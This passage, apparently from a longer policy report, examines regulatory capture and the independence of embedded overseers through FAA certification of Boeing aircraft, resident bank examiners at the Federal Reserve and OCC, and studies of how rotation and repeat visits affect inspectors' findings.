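One case involved the cable that moves the MAX's rudder, which fragments can cut if an engine breaks apart. In 1997 the FAA had told Boeing that it would expect better protection for the cable on any later 737 with new engines. When Boeing sought approval for the MAX, FAA managers offered it a way to comply without changing the design. At least six FAA specialists refused to agree. The dispute went to a review board, which called in a panel of experts, and in January 2017 the panel found that the managers' method did not meet the minimum level of safety. The responsible manager replied that the agency had followed its procedures, and accepted the design.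 The committee counted at least 18 FAA officials who had recommended against this.

Another case concerned the 787, whose wings are made largely of carbon fibre and conduct lightning poorly. Boeing had protected part of the wing with copper foil to keep lightning from igniting the fuel. It then decided the foil was unnecessary and built about 40 sets of wings without it before asking the FAA. The FAA's Boeing office rejected the change on 22 February 2019. Boeing appealed, and a week later FAA managers reversed the decision. One FAA official told the committee's staff that Boeing had built so many wings to make a refusal too expensive. The FAA's head of aviation safety replied that a manufacturer may build whatever it likes at its own financial risk, as long as it delivers only aircraft the FAA has approved.

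Like Gawadzinski at Southwest, these managers knew of the objections and had the power to act on them. Capture is therefore a more plausible explanation here than for MCAS, though it is not proven. Managers may legitimately overrule specialists, who sometimes ask for more safety than the rules require, and in the committee's account neither the rudder cable nor the missing foil has caused an accident. The 787's batteries are a stronger example. According to a former FAA engineer, a colleague proposed enclosing them in a steel box, and managers left the decision to Boeing's unit, which decided against it. After two battery incidents in January 2013, the FAA grounded the 787 and then required a steel box.

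FAA staff also believed industry had too much influence. In a survey of the agency's safety organisation that ended in February 2020, 56 percent of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety organisation's staff responded, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to do so. But 71 percent said their immediate manager supported safety, so the respondents were not simply hostile to management, and their complaint was mainly about senior leaders.

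The FAA's engineers did not understand MCAS well enough to raise objections that could be overruled. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident. The FAA's guidance also dealt poorly with new technology, such as MCAS, in an existing type of aircraft.

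Boeing's silence was only partly to blame for this. The FAA had also given up reviewing the safety documents, staffed its Boeing office thinly, and failed to pass on what its own test pilots knew. No one at the agency was in charge of the whole certification. When FAA staff reviewed the documents after the Lion Air crash, they found that Boeing's safety assessment was not clear enough for an independent reviewer to understand how MCAS worked with other systems. An experienced engineer might have asked questions about that in 2016. The joint panel thought that engineers who knew the details would probably have demanded a special review, which would have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots.

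This resembles Davis-Besse more than Southwest, except that most of the FAA staff who mattered never saw the new MCAS at all.

### What rotation could have changed

Rotation would not have reduced the pressure on unit members, because their replacements would also have worked for Boeing. It might even have done harm, since a newcomer would have been less likely than the unit member in 2016 to see why repeated activation was dangerous.

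It also would not have given the FAA the information the agency lacked. A new engineer in its Boeing office would have received the same incomplete papers and, knowing less about the 737, would have been less able to question them. The office was already short of experienced people.

Rotation has some promise only for the managers who overruled their engineers. They were FAA employees, and some may have grown too used to seeing problems as Boeing saw them. A manager from another part of the agency might have been readier to back the 18 officials who objected to the rudder design. But an FAA employee quoted in the 2020 survey said that industry representatives "just keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want". If that is right, the FAA would have had to replace the people at the top of the chain, and their successors would have faced the same delivery schedules and the same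 appeals from Boeing.

### A new law and small penalties

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addressed several of these failures. The FAA must now approve each unit member a manufacturer of large aircraft selects, and must give each of them an adviser at the agency. The company may not stop unit members from contacting the FAA, and interfering with their work carries civil penalties. Manufacturers must also disclose how a system works if it can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. That rule would have required Boeing to explain MCAS even under another name.

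The law restored the direct contact with the FAA that earlier designees had and gave the agency a say over who does the work. But a unit member who annoys Boeing's managers still depends on Boeing for a salary, and the FAA can prove interference only if someone reports it.

In a report, staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, then under a Republican chairman, concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how fast pilots react to an MCAS failure in the repaired MAX. By then everyone at the agency knew what MCAS was and what it had done, so better information is not always enough to prevent such influence. The staff also wrote that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the Inspector General's review of the crashes.

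The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations that the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General made in 2021. But the Inspector General thought it was unclear whether the FAA's structure could identify future high-risk problems in Boeing's unit, even after the steps the agency had taken against undue pressure. Gates (2021) reported in the Seattle Times article *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that the auditors wanted the FAA to do more than it already had in response to the crashes.

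Fines have been too small to change Boeing's incentives. In August 2020 the FAA proposed penalties of about $1.25 million, mostly because managors at Boeing's 787 factory in South Carolina had allegedly pressed or interfered with unit members who were inspecting aircraft. Boeing's gross profit in 2018 was nearly $20 billion, so it earned that much in a little over half an hour. A fine can still matter if it embarrasses a manager or encourages a unit member to speak up. Enforcement actions by the FAA's aircraft certification staff also fell by 90 percent between 2012 and 2019, GAO found, as the agency turned to counselling and training.

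The problem persisted in August 2021, when the head of the FAA's Boeing office wrote to the company that its culture appeared to hamper unit members from communicating openly with the agency. About a third of the 32 unit members sampled had told the FAA that they had difficulty acting independently. The sample was too small, and the questions too different, to compare this result with the 39 percent from 2016. In 2022 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years instead of the usual five, which gave the agency an earlier chance to withdraw it. But the threat of withdrawal is not very credible when the agency does not have the staff to do the work itself.

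### What the expert panel found in 2024

The 2020 law also required an outside panel to examine how manufacturers use their delegated powers. Its report on Boeing, which the FAA published in February 2024, draws on more than 4,000 pages of company documents, seven surveys and over 250 interviews at six sites. The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

Boeing had by then reorganised its unit to give members more distance from the managers whose work they checked. The panel thought this was an improvement, according to an extract from Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024). But the new structure still left room for retaliation, particularly through salaries and the rankings Boeing uses to decide whom to lay off. Because a manager can give other reasons for these decisions, a unit member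 who gets a poor pay rise after an adverse finding may never learn whether the two were connected.

Some interviewees doubted that they could use Boeing's reporting systems without facing retaliation. Koenig (2024), writing for the Associated Press, adds that Boeing's safety training and procedures kept changing, which confused employees. Employees who are unsure how to raise a concern are less likely to raise it.

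The findings do not measure how often retaliation happened, and doubts about a reporting system can persist after the conduct that caused them has stopped. Still, the panel reviewed Boeing three years after Congress had prohibited interference. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on the report, one senator said that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunity for retaliation but that interference was still occurring. The panel had given Boeing six months to produce a plan, and the head of the FAA cut this to 90 days. In a September 2024 statement on its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations. Boeing was responsible for 44 of them, the FAA for seven, and both for the other two.

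### A missing panel and the return of the inspectors

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have held the plug in place. The expert panel had begun its work before the accident, according to AviationPros's *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’*, so its criticisms were not simply a reaction to it.

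The missing bolts were a mistake in building one aircraft, unlike MCAS, which was a flaw in the design of every MAX. They also show a limit to taking delegated powers back. Every new aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate to confirm that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing these certificates for the MAX in 2019 and had issued them itself ever since. An FAA official had therefore certified the Alaska Airlines aircraft despite the missing bolts. By the final inspection, the plug was behind a cabin wall, where no inspector would have seen it, so being independent of Boeing did little to help.

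The FAA responded by sending more inspectors into the factories of Boeing and of Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselages. Its administrator, Mike Whitaker, told the Senate in June 2024 that the agency had been too hands-off and relied too much on auditing paperwork. An inspector on the factory floor can watch workers open and close a door plug and ask who recorded it. This change moved the FAA away from delegation and toward the NRC's model, which brings back that model's risks. A limit on the length of an assignment could make sense for these inspectors, unlike for Boeing's unit members.

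The FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for another three years from June 2025. In September it announced that Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks. The FAA argued that this would free its inspectors to spend more time watching production, where the door-plug mistake occurred.

Alternating weeks also lets the agency compare its own inspectors fairly with the company's, which it has rarely been able to do. The aircraft come off the same production line, so both groups should find about the same number of defects. If Boeing's unit members consistently found fewer, that would suggest they were missing defects or felt unable to report them. The comparison would be less useful if Boeing could choose which aircraft to finish in which week. It would also not cover design work, in which a unit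 member may be the only person outside the project team to examine a new system before the aircraft flies with passengers.

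## Examiners resident in large banks

Bank examiners work in much larger teams than the NRC's residents, and the public sees little of what they find. The largest American banking groups, such as JPMorgan Chase, have examiners from two federal agencies. The Federal Reserve supervises the holding companies, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, supervises the national banks they own. Anthropic has used these examiners as an analogy for outside evaluators working in AI companies.

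### Teams, access and decisions

The Federal Reserve has a Board of Governors in Washington and 12 regional Reserve Banks, which carry out most of the daily supervision. In 2010 it set up a joint programme for the largest firms. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2017) counted 13 firms in the programme, nine of them supervised by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed), and about 469 full-time examiners. According to GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), the OCC had about 720 examiners for 20 large banks. Both agencies therefore had about 36 examiners per institution, compared with two resident inspectors at most nuclear plants, though some of the examiners were specialists who covered several institutions.

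The examiners meet regularly with the bank's managers and read the internal reports the managers use to run the business. They also examine particular activities in depth, such as how the bank approves loans or how effective its auditors are. In a horizontal examination, the Federal Reserve uses staff from different Reserve Banks to compare the same function at several banks. This provides a check on a resident team, because an examiner who has accepted one bank's explanation may hear a better one elsewhere.

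A bank examiner usually has more room for judgement than Ruth Pell had with her late valve test. The rules may require a bank to manage its risks soundly without specifying how much risk is too much. GAO notes that bias is hard to identify definitively in decisions that require substantial judgement.

At the OCC, a lead examiner combines the team's conclusions in a memorandum, which specialists and managers review. The examiner-in-charge, who heads the team at that bank, then signs the letter to the bank. A serious problem becomes a "matter requiring attention", which the bank's directors must receive in writing. Formal enforcement actions, such as an order to stop a practice, also need approval from a deputy comptroller, an executive who oversees several banks.

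The Federal Reserve gives its resident teams less power over ratings. Each team recommends a rating for its firm, but a committee of senior officials from the Board and the Reserve Banks makes the final decision and can rewrite the letter. A banker who wins over the team's leader still has to persuade officials who do not work with him every day.

The OCC publishes its formal enforcement actions, but matters requiring attention stay confidential, as does most of what examiners learn. Supervisors argue that publicity could start a run on a bank and that bankers would be less frank if their answers might become public. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from noticing when one team is more lenient than another. Researchers have compared federal and state supervisors using confidential ratings that depositors and journalists cannot see. Even the risk officers at the Reserve Banks had no access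 to confidential supervisory information, so their annual risk reports left supervision out.

### Five years for some, twenty for others

Both agencies rotate the people who run the teams. The rules that GAO described in 2017 and 2019 were looser for everyone else:

| Position | Rotation rule |
|---|---|
| Federal Reserve team manager | Every 5 years |
| OCC examiner-in-charge | To a different bank every 5 years |
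| OCC team lead, who heads work on one type of risk | To a different position every 10 years, possibly at the same bank |
| Other OCC large-bank examiners | None |
| OCC deputy comptroller | None |

An OCC team lead could spend ten years on a bank's credit risk and another ten on its asset management without leaving the bank. In August 2018 the OCC's rotation policy covered only 23.2 percent of its large-bank staff. The others belonged to a union whose agreement with the agency did not include rotation. The OCC wanted to extend the policy to them but had not set a date for doing so.

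The case for rotating only the leaders is that they have the most influence over findings, and the team keeps its knowledge of the bank when they move. But a new leader depends on the examiners who stayed, and if they have come to share the bank's views, she may learn their view of the bank before forming her own. The deputy comptrollers, who had the most power, had held their posts for about three and a half years on average, so a five-year limit would have changed little for them.

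### Beim and the New York Fed

In 2009 the president of the New York Fed, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study its supervision before the financial crisis. Beim found that a number of New York Fed staff thought supervisors had shown "excessive deference" to banks, and so had looked for problems less aggressively and followed them up less forcefully. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." In an interview quoted in PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), Beim said that senior officers later asked him to remove the remark and that he refused.

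Three weeks is too short for the slow attachment that a tour limit is meant to prevent. The supervisor may have been describing colleagues who had been there longer, or a habit of deference that newcomers picked up from the team. In either case, a new arrival would not have been independent for long. However, this is only one person's remark, and Beim put it in a footnote.

Beim's report found fault at both levels. The relationship managers, who dealt most closely with the banks, were often reluctant to press the banks for changes. CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014) reports that some interviewees blamed the managers' lack of seniority, training, experience and confidence. Replacing the managers more often would have made the problem worse.

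Their superiors also discouraged dissent. According to Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed* (2014), Beim described managers who used consensus and layers of vetting to water down findings, and examiners who were afraid to contradict them. Beim later told Congress that the New York Fed had suffered from weak capture, because its deference to the firms kept it from enforcing the rules strictly. His evidence came largely from the supervisors' own accounts, given after a crisis that had made their earlier decisions look bad. But they were criticising their own institution, which makes their accounts more credible than the same criticism from the banks' critics.

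The Federal Reserve now presents vetting as a protection against capture, although Beim found that it weakened findings. Vetting can do both, because a second reviewer may notice that an examiner has been too kind to the bank, or may remove the one sentence that the bank would have disliked. Its overall effect depends on whether reviewers strengthen findings as often as they soften them, which the agency can learn only if it records the changes.

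### Carmen Segarra's recordings

Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in October 2011 as a specialist in legal compliance and worked on its team of examiners at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank lacked an adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed, and the New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations, which the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life made public in September 2014.

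Segarra said she lost her job for acting on Beim's recommendations when the New York Fed had not, according to CU Times' *N.Y. Fed Report Stirs Corporate CU Failures* (2014). The New York Fed said it had dismissed her for poor performance, and it categorically rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision. She sued, but a judge dismissed the case on a narrow point of law without deciding whether the supervisors had been too lenient.

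One recording concerned a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander that the head of the examiners' team at Goldman considered "legal but shady". After the examiners questioned Goldman about it, one of them worried that their questions might discourage the bank from disclosing such deals in future, and suggested assuring Goldman that being curious did not mean they were criticizing it.

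Braithwaite's friendly inspectors also learned more, but the information is useless to an examiner who never criticises a bank for fear that its staff will stop talking. The recording does not show whether the Goldman team went that far, because the deal was legal and the team had limited grounds for stopping it.

Segarra was stationed at Goldman too and was stricter than her superiors, so being on site had not captured everyone. If she was right about the conflicts policy, the fault lay with the person who ran the team and those who supported him. Or they may have honestly disagreed with a new colleague about whether Goldman's existing documents amounted to a policy. The recordings are better evidence that examiners were cautious and deferential than that anyone suppressed a finding to help Goldman.

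American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture* reports a later case in which a former Goldman employee admitted illegally obtaining confidential documents from a friend who worked at the New York Fed. Rules on vetting or ratings could not have prevented this, because the friend handed over what he had.

### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. One of its traders was nicknamed "the London Whale" because the office's positions were so large. The Federal Reserve's Inspector General reviewed the New York Fed's supervision of the office and published the results in October 2014.

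The supervisors had identified risks in the Chief Investment Office well before the losses. One team of examiners recommended a full examination for 2009, and the team responsible for JPMorgan planned a narrower one for 2010. The New York Fed did not carry out either examination or discuss the plans with the OCC, the primary supervisor of JPMorgan's national bank. The Inspector General attributed this to competing priorities, limited staff and weak planning that depended too much on particular individuals.

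In 2011 the New York Fed reorganised its supervision, partly in response to Beim's report. Many of the people who knew JPMorgan left the team, which lost their knowledge of the bank's Chief Investment Office. The NRC had also lacked this kind of institutional memory at Davis-Besse.

The examiners close to the bank had therefore noticed the right office. They and their managers failed mainly in how they planned the work and passed it on. The Inspector General could not say whether an examination would have uncovered the faults that led to the losses. Nothing in the review suggests that anyone dropped the examinations to please JPMorgan.

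### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, after its customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. It had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, and most of its deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover fully. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco supervised it without a resident team like Goldman's, because the bank was too small for the programme for the largest firms.

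The Federal Reserve's review, published that April by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, found that the supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew. In 2020 and 2021 they had noted weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk, but they did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. When the bank failed, it had 31 open findings, about three times as many as comparable banks. The supervisors had downgraded the bank the previous summer and begun preparing an enforcement action, but they never finished it.

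The staff on the case therefore did speak up, but too slowly, and Barr put much of the blame on people above them. Congress had relaxed the rules for banks of this size in 2018, and the Board had relaxed them further. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion.

Barr was judging policies that his predecessor had introduced, so he had some interest in blaming them, but an earlier GAO report supports part of his account. In 2019, *Bank Supervision* recommended that the Federal Reserve update its guidelines on when to escalate from a supervisory finding to stronger action. The Federal Reserve had not done so when Silicon Valley Bank failed. With clearer guidelines, the San Francisco supervisors might have acted sooner, although they would still have had to recognise how quickly the depositors could leave.

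### What GAO found missing at the Federal Reserve

GAO's 2017 report examined whether the Federal Reserve could detect and limit capture in its programme for the largest firms. The auditors reviewed policies, interviewed staff and looked for weak points, but did not try to measure how many examiners were captured.

The Reserve Banks followed different rules about recording disagreement. An internal review in 2015 could not determine whether examiners in New York and Richmond had considered dissenting views properly, because the documents contained too little detail. The following year the Inspector General found that some team managers in New York did not let examiners talk to the bank unless the manager was present, while others encouraged open discussion. None of the four Reserve Banks in the programme had a formal way for an examiner to report a disagreement outside the chain of command.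 The Federal Reserve began to introduce one in August 2017, and teams now had to show the central committee where their members disagreed.

GAO also found poor records of where examiners went when they left:

| Examiners for the largest firms who left, 2011 to July 2016 | Number |
|---|---|
| All departures | 198 |
| Left for the financial industry | 80 |
| Of these, joined one of the largest firms | 37 |
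| Next employer unknown | 71 |

Of the 127 whose next employer was known, almost two-thirds stayed in finance, a category that included some law firms and consultants. This is roughly what one would expect of people whose main skill is understanding banks. It means that the examiners who remained could realistically hope for a job in the industry, though it does not show that those who left had been lenient.

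For a year after leaving the regulator, a senior examiner may not join a bank whose supervision he led for at least two months of his final year. In 2016 the Federal Reserve extended this rule from the head of each team to other senior members. The rule did not cover the leaders of horizontal examinations, who might have had job offers from several of the banks they compared. The Federal Reserve also reviews the last 12 months of an examiner's work on a bank if he leaves to join it. GAO pointed out that the Federal Reserve could not apply these rules reliably if it did not know where examiners had gone to work.

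GAO made six recommendations, and by late 2024 it was satisfied that the Federal Reserve had met all of them. The Fed had written a common manual for the programme, set up regular reviews and begun to record examiners' previous and next employers, although departing staff in Washington did not have to disclose their plans. Its new risk-management framework covered damage to its reputation but did not mention capture by name. GAO accepted this on the grounds that capture would count as a risk to reputation.

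### Nine drafts of a letter

GAO criticized the OCC more strongly in 2019. Its auditors looked at the papers from three examinations and found no record of how the teams had decided what action to take. In two of them, examiners had proposed matters requiring attention that did not appear in the final letter to the bank. According to the papers from one of these, the bank had started to address the problem and another regulator planned to look at it. Those may have been good reasons to drop the matter, but the papers did not show who had dropped it or why.

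OCC policy required teams to delete earlier drafts of letters. One final letter was evidently the ninth version, but the other eight were gone. A reviewer could have compared the drafts to see whether a finding became weaker, and perhaps at whose request. According to American Banker's *OCC needs better processes for avoiding regulatory capture*, the agency told GAO that keeping drafts "serves little purpose" and that extra papers would make the useful ones harder to find. But it had identified no problem with storage cost or capacity.

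The OCC also kept few records of its conversations with banks. Almost half of the 69 staff whom GAO interviewed said their teams met with the bank to discuss proposed findings before the formal closing meeting. Such meetings can correct mistakes, but they also give bankers a chance to argue a finding down before it becomes official. Some bankers earned bonuses for avoiding OCC action.

Bankers sometimes bypassed the examiners and went to OCC executives in Washington. Six of the interviewees said some executives dealt with the bank themselves and might not tell the examiners. FAA staff had made a similar complaint about companies that kept going to more senior officials. The OCC did not require executives to record these conversations, and told GAO it did not consider contacts with banks during examinations to be related to capture.

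To assess the risk of capture, the OCC tracked only the tone of its press coverage and whether examiners had rotated on time. Neither measure would reveal a lenient examiner, because confidentiality keeps most findings out of the newspapers and the rotation figures show only that examiners changed jobs when they were due to.

The agency disagreed with five of GAO's nine recommendations, but by June 2026 it had carried out seven to GAO's satisfaction. It broadened its assessment of capture and began to consider where former staff went to work. Its examiners must now explain in writing why a proposed matter requiring attention did not reach the final letter. GAO accepted this change and stricter document standards as an answer to three recommendations, including the one about keeping drafts. The explanation is useful, but the people who dropped the finding may be the ones who write it, and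 keeping the drafts would have let someone check their account.

Two recommendations were still open. One asked the OCC to track examiners' informal suggestions to banks, which require no response. The OCC refused, so an examiner could keep repeating a suggestion when she should have issued a formal finding, and this might go unnoticed. The other asked the OCC to check for conflicts of interest before assigning examiners to a bank. The OCC objected that this would shift responsibility away from the employees, and by October 2024 its project to supply the necessary data was running late.

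### Should examiners leave the building?

In 2013 a group of foreign reviewers advised the OCC to move its teams out of the banks and into shared offices where practical. They thought examiners from different teams would then share more information and the agency could reassign staff more easily. They also warned that examiners might "get stale" and become too familiar with a bank's middle managers, which would at least look like capture.

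The OCC began to move its resident examiners out of banks, then reversed the policy in 2017. The Comptroller, who heads the agency, said that moving them was not practical. He thought that rotating examiners and using specialists who worked across several banks gave enough protection. The office that assessed the OCC's risks had not formally analysed his decision. That same year, Federal Reserve officials told GAO that they were increasingly moving their staff off bank premises, partly to make cultural capture less likely.

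Neither agency appears to have tested whether examiners' location changed their findings, although the OCC could have compared the teams it had moved with those it had not. Without such evidence, the argument depends on what an examiner gains by working inside the bank. She needs to be on site less than a nuclear inspector, who must see the pumps, because a bank's records are mostly electronic and she can visit its offices for meetings. But bankers may mention things in a corridor that they would not put in an email, and an examiner on site can more easily find a junior trader and check with him what his manager has told her.

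Examiners moved to another building would eat lunch with bank staff less often, but they would still depend on the bank's reports and have the prospect of a job there. The move also would not have changed how the New York Fed vetted findings or planned the JPMorgan examinations. The reviewers' first argument for a shared office is stronger. An examiner who sits beside colleagues assigned to other banks can ask them whether her bank's explanation is normal.

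### Fewer findings since 2025

Michelle Bowman, who became the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision in June 2025, argued that examiners had spent too much time on procedures and paperwork and too little on the risks that make banks fail. Her critics could point to Barr's conclusion that supervisors had been too hesitant. The case of Silicon Valley Bank gives some support to both views. Supervisors had issued many findings against it, but they did not issue a formal one on the interest-rate risk that helped to destroy it until four months before the bank failed.

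In principles made public in November 2025, the Federal Reserve told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. It also planned to cut the staff of the Board's supervision division by about 30 percent by the end of 2026. In October 2025 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed limiting matters requiring attention mainly to problems that could materially harm a bank's finances and to violations of law.

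A higher threshold may help examiners pick out the serious problems from the trivial ones. It also makes capture harder to detect, because an examiner who lets something pass can say, perhaps correctly, that it was not material. Before a bank has lost any money from a problem, the evidence that it is material will often come from the bank itself.

The Federal Reserve's principles go further by limiting how examiners check that a bank has fixed a problem. If examiners have rated the bank's internal auditors satisfactory, they are to rely on those auditors to confirm the fix instead of testing it again themselves. Internal auditors know the bank well and are supposed to be independent of the managers they check, but the bank employs them, just as Boeing employs its unit members.

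## What studies of repeat visits, rotation and pay have measured

Limits on how long an overseer stays at one site, and rules about who pays them, rest on assumptions about how people behave when they check the same organisation for years or when it employs them. Researchers have measured some of this behaviour among restaurant inspectors, factory auditors, medical device investigators and bank supervisors. These people mostly visit and leave, so the results apply only loosely to overseers based permanently at the organisation they check.

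Most of the studies count inspectors' findings, which are hard to interpret because a drop can have several causes. Suppose an inspector reports twelve violations at a chemical plant in her first year and eight in her third. She may have become more lenient, the plant may have fixed the problems she reported, or she may be bored and checking less thoroughly, without feeling any sympathy for the plant.

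If the plant had really improved, an inspector new to it would also find few violations the next day. It is harder to tell leniency from boredom, because the count of violations is the same whether the inspector saw one and left it out or never noticed it.

### A new inspector at the restaurant

Restaurants in Florida sometimes get a new inspector, which is close to a visit from a stranger. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018) found that a new inspector reported 13 to 18 percent more violations than the previous inspector had on his second visit.

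Inspectors differ in strictness and in the kinds of violation they care about, which could explain part of any such gap. The 13 to 18 percent gap is what remained after Jin and Lee controlled for these differences. They think it is probably because inspectors pay more attention on a first visit than on later ones.

Real improvement is a poor explanation, since a new inspector should also have found the restaurant cleaner. The evidence that the cause is inattention rather than leniency is weaker. Inspectors do not record violations they notice but ignore, so some apparent inattention could be kindness to a familiar cook. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. Rotation would help with both problems. A ban on gifts would do nothing for a bored inspector, but a new checklist or a different part of the building might help.

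An inspection that finds more violations is not always better. In their book on regulatory unreasonableness, Bardach and Kagan described novice inspectors who cited everything because they could not yet judge which violations were dangerous. Inspectors who are new to a building may do the same, so some of the extra 13 to 18 percent of violations that newcomers find could be trivial.

### Returning to the same factory

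Global brands hire auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories use child labour, underpay workers or lock the fire exits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, carried out by one of the largest auditing companies from 2004 to 2009. It counted only violations that the company said its auditors interpreted the same way everywhere.

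Their statistical model compared audits of the same factory with one another, so lasting differences between factories could not produce the results. It also took account of how many times the factory had been audited before. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations, and the model estimated how far various circumstances moved that number:

| Circumstance | Change in violations per audit |
|---|---|
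| Someone on the team has audited the factory before | −0.3 |
| The supplier or its agent pays, instead of the buyer | −0.6 |
| The team is all female instead of all male | +0.35 |
| The team's best-trained member has taken one more course | +0.14 |
| It is the factory's second audit instead of its first | −0.9 |
| It is the factory's fourth audit instead of its first | −2.8 |

Audits by a returning auditor recorded about 4 percent fewer violations. This difference is small compared with the drop of 2.8 violations by a factory's fourth audit. In the model, that drop is associated with the sequence of audits, regardless of who carried them out. Auditor familiarity therefore accounts for only a small part of the decline in the raw counts.

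Some of the larger decline may reflect concealment rather than improvement. A factory that has been through three audits knows what auditors look for, and may have learned to keep a second set of wage records or send child workers home before an audit. A new auditor could miss this as easily as a returning one. The 4 percent measures only the part of the decline that depends on the same auditor returning.

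The estimate also does not show whether the effect grows with each visit, because the researchers marked a team as familiar if any member had been to the factory earlier in the period, whether once or five times. The auditing company assigned staff by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, not at random, and Short and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured factor could have influenced both the assignments and the violations. They also could not tell why returning auditors reported fewer violations.

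They did separate familiarity with one factory from experience of the job. Teams with a longer-serving member found more violations, although each extra year added less. The published coefficients imply that the benefit peaks after roughly nine years at the auditing company, or seven to eleven allowing for rounding. An auditor can gain that experience at many factories, so moving her after a few visits need not waste it. A nuclear inspector loses more by moving because more of his knowledge is specific to one plant.

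The evidence on experience is less encouraging for public inspectors. Short and colleagues cite two studies in which more experienced government officials were less strict. They also cite work by Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen that linked continuing relationships with milder penalties and larger inspection groups with stricter enforcement. The finding on group size gives some support to posting a second resident at a nuclear plant.

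Managers at several auditing companies told Short and colleagues that sending the same auditor back could make an audit quicker and cheaper, and few were worried about the practice. The savings are easier to see than the violations that a familiar auditor leaves out.

### Recalls as a check on the inspector

Researchers can avoid some of the problems with counting violations by looking at what happens after an inspection. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) did this for American medical device factories, which the Food and Drug Administration inspects and whose defective devices may later be recalled. Ball explained in Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study* that a drop in violations might reflect better conditions, whereas recalls are hard to manipulate.

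The researchers matched 4,767 inspections with 2,863 recalls over seven years. They estimated the recall hazard, the rate at which recalls occur at a plant at a given time. Compared with an investigator's first visit to a plant, the hazard was 21 percent higher after the second visit and 57 percent higher after the third. A good inspection result reliably predicted fewer recalls only when the investigator was new to the plant.

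If plants had really improved between visits, recalls should have fallen, so these results count against improvement as the explanation for fewer findings on repeat visits. They do not fit simple leniency very well either. In their online appendix, Ball and colleagues tested whether returning investigators were less likely to classify an inspection as needing official action, the most serious outcome, and found no clear link. Siemsen suggested that familiarity lets the plant relax its standards. If so, part of the change is in the plant's behaviour, and a regulator that watched only its own inspectors for signs of sympathy would miss it.

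The agency might also have sent the same investigators back to plants that were already dangerous, but the researchers found that the previous inspection's result did not predict whether an investigator would return. Plants whose devices needed premarket approval, the most demanding route to the market, did tend to get repeat investigators, but the main analysis accounted for the type of device. The increase in recalls also appeared when the researchers looked only at routine inspections, and when they compared each investigator's visits with one another. It remains possible that investigators who know a plant well are better at persuading it to recall faulty products, in which case some of the additional recalls would be a success.

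The data include 1,285 second visits but only 171 third visits and 114 later ones, so the 57 percent figure is based on far fewer cases than the 21 percent figure.

The order of visits also seems to have mattered. In 73 percent of repeat visits, the investigator had also carried out the plant's previous inspection, and each additional visit of this kind was associated with a recall hazard about 22 percent higher. When an investigator returned after a colleague had inspected the plant in between, the hazard was about 40 percent lower. A colleague's single visit seems unlikely to explain a drop that large, which may partly reflect which plants had this pattern of visits. Still, the result suggests that an overseer can return without the same harm if someone else has inspected the plant in the meantime. The NRC's rule that a resident must spend four years elsewhere before returning to a plant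 is consistent with this, though the NRC did not base it on device recalls.

*Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a press release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher, says that rotating inspectors could prevent 100 recalls a year, or 20 percent. According to DOTmed (2017), the FDA would spend about $800,000 more on travel. That would be about $8,000 for each recall avoided.

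The 20 percent estimate looks optimistic because two-thirds of the inspections were already first visits, which rotation would not have changed. If every plant had the same underlying risk, and fourth and later visits were no worse than third ones, replacing all repeat visits with first visits would have cut recalls by about 8 percent. The true figure could be higher because plants with repeat investigators tended to have more recalls to begin with. Both estimates assume that familiarity caused the additional recalls. Even an 8 percent reduction would probably justify the cost of the travel.

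### Two bank supervisors who take turns

Many American banks have a state charter, and both state and federal supervisors examine them. Since the 1990s the two have taken turns at fixed intervals of 12 or 18 months, so the supervisor's arrival does not depend on how the bank is doing. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this schedule to compare how strictly the two judged the same banks.

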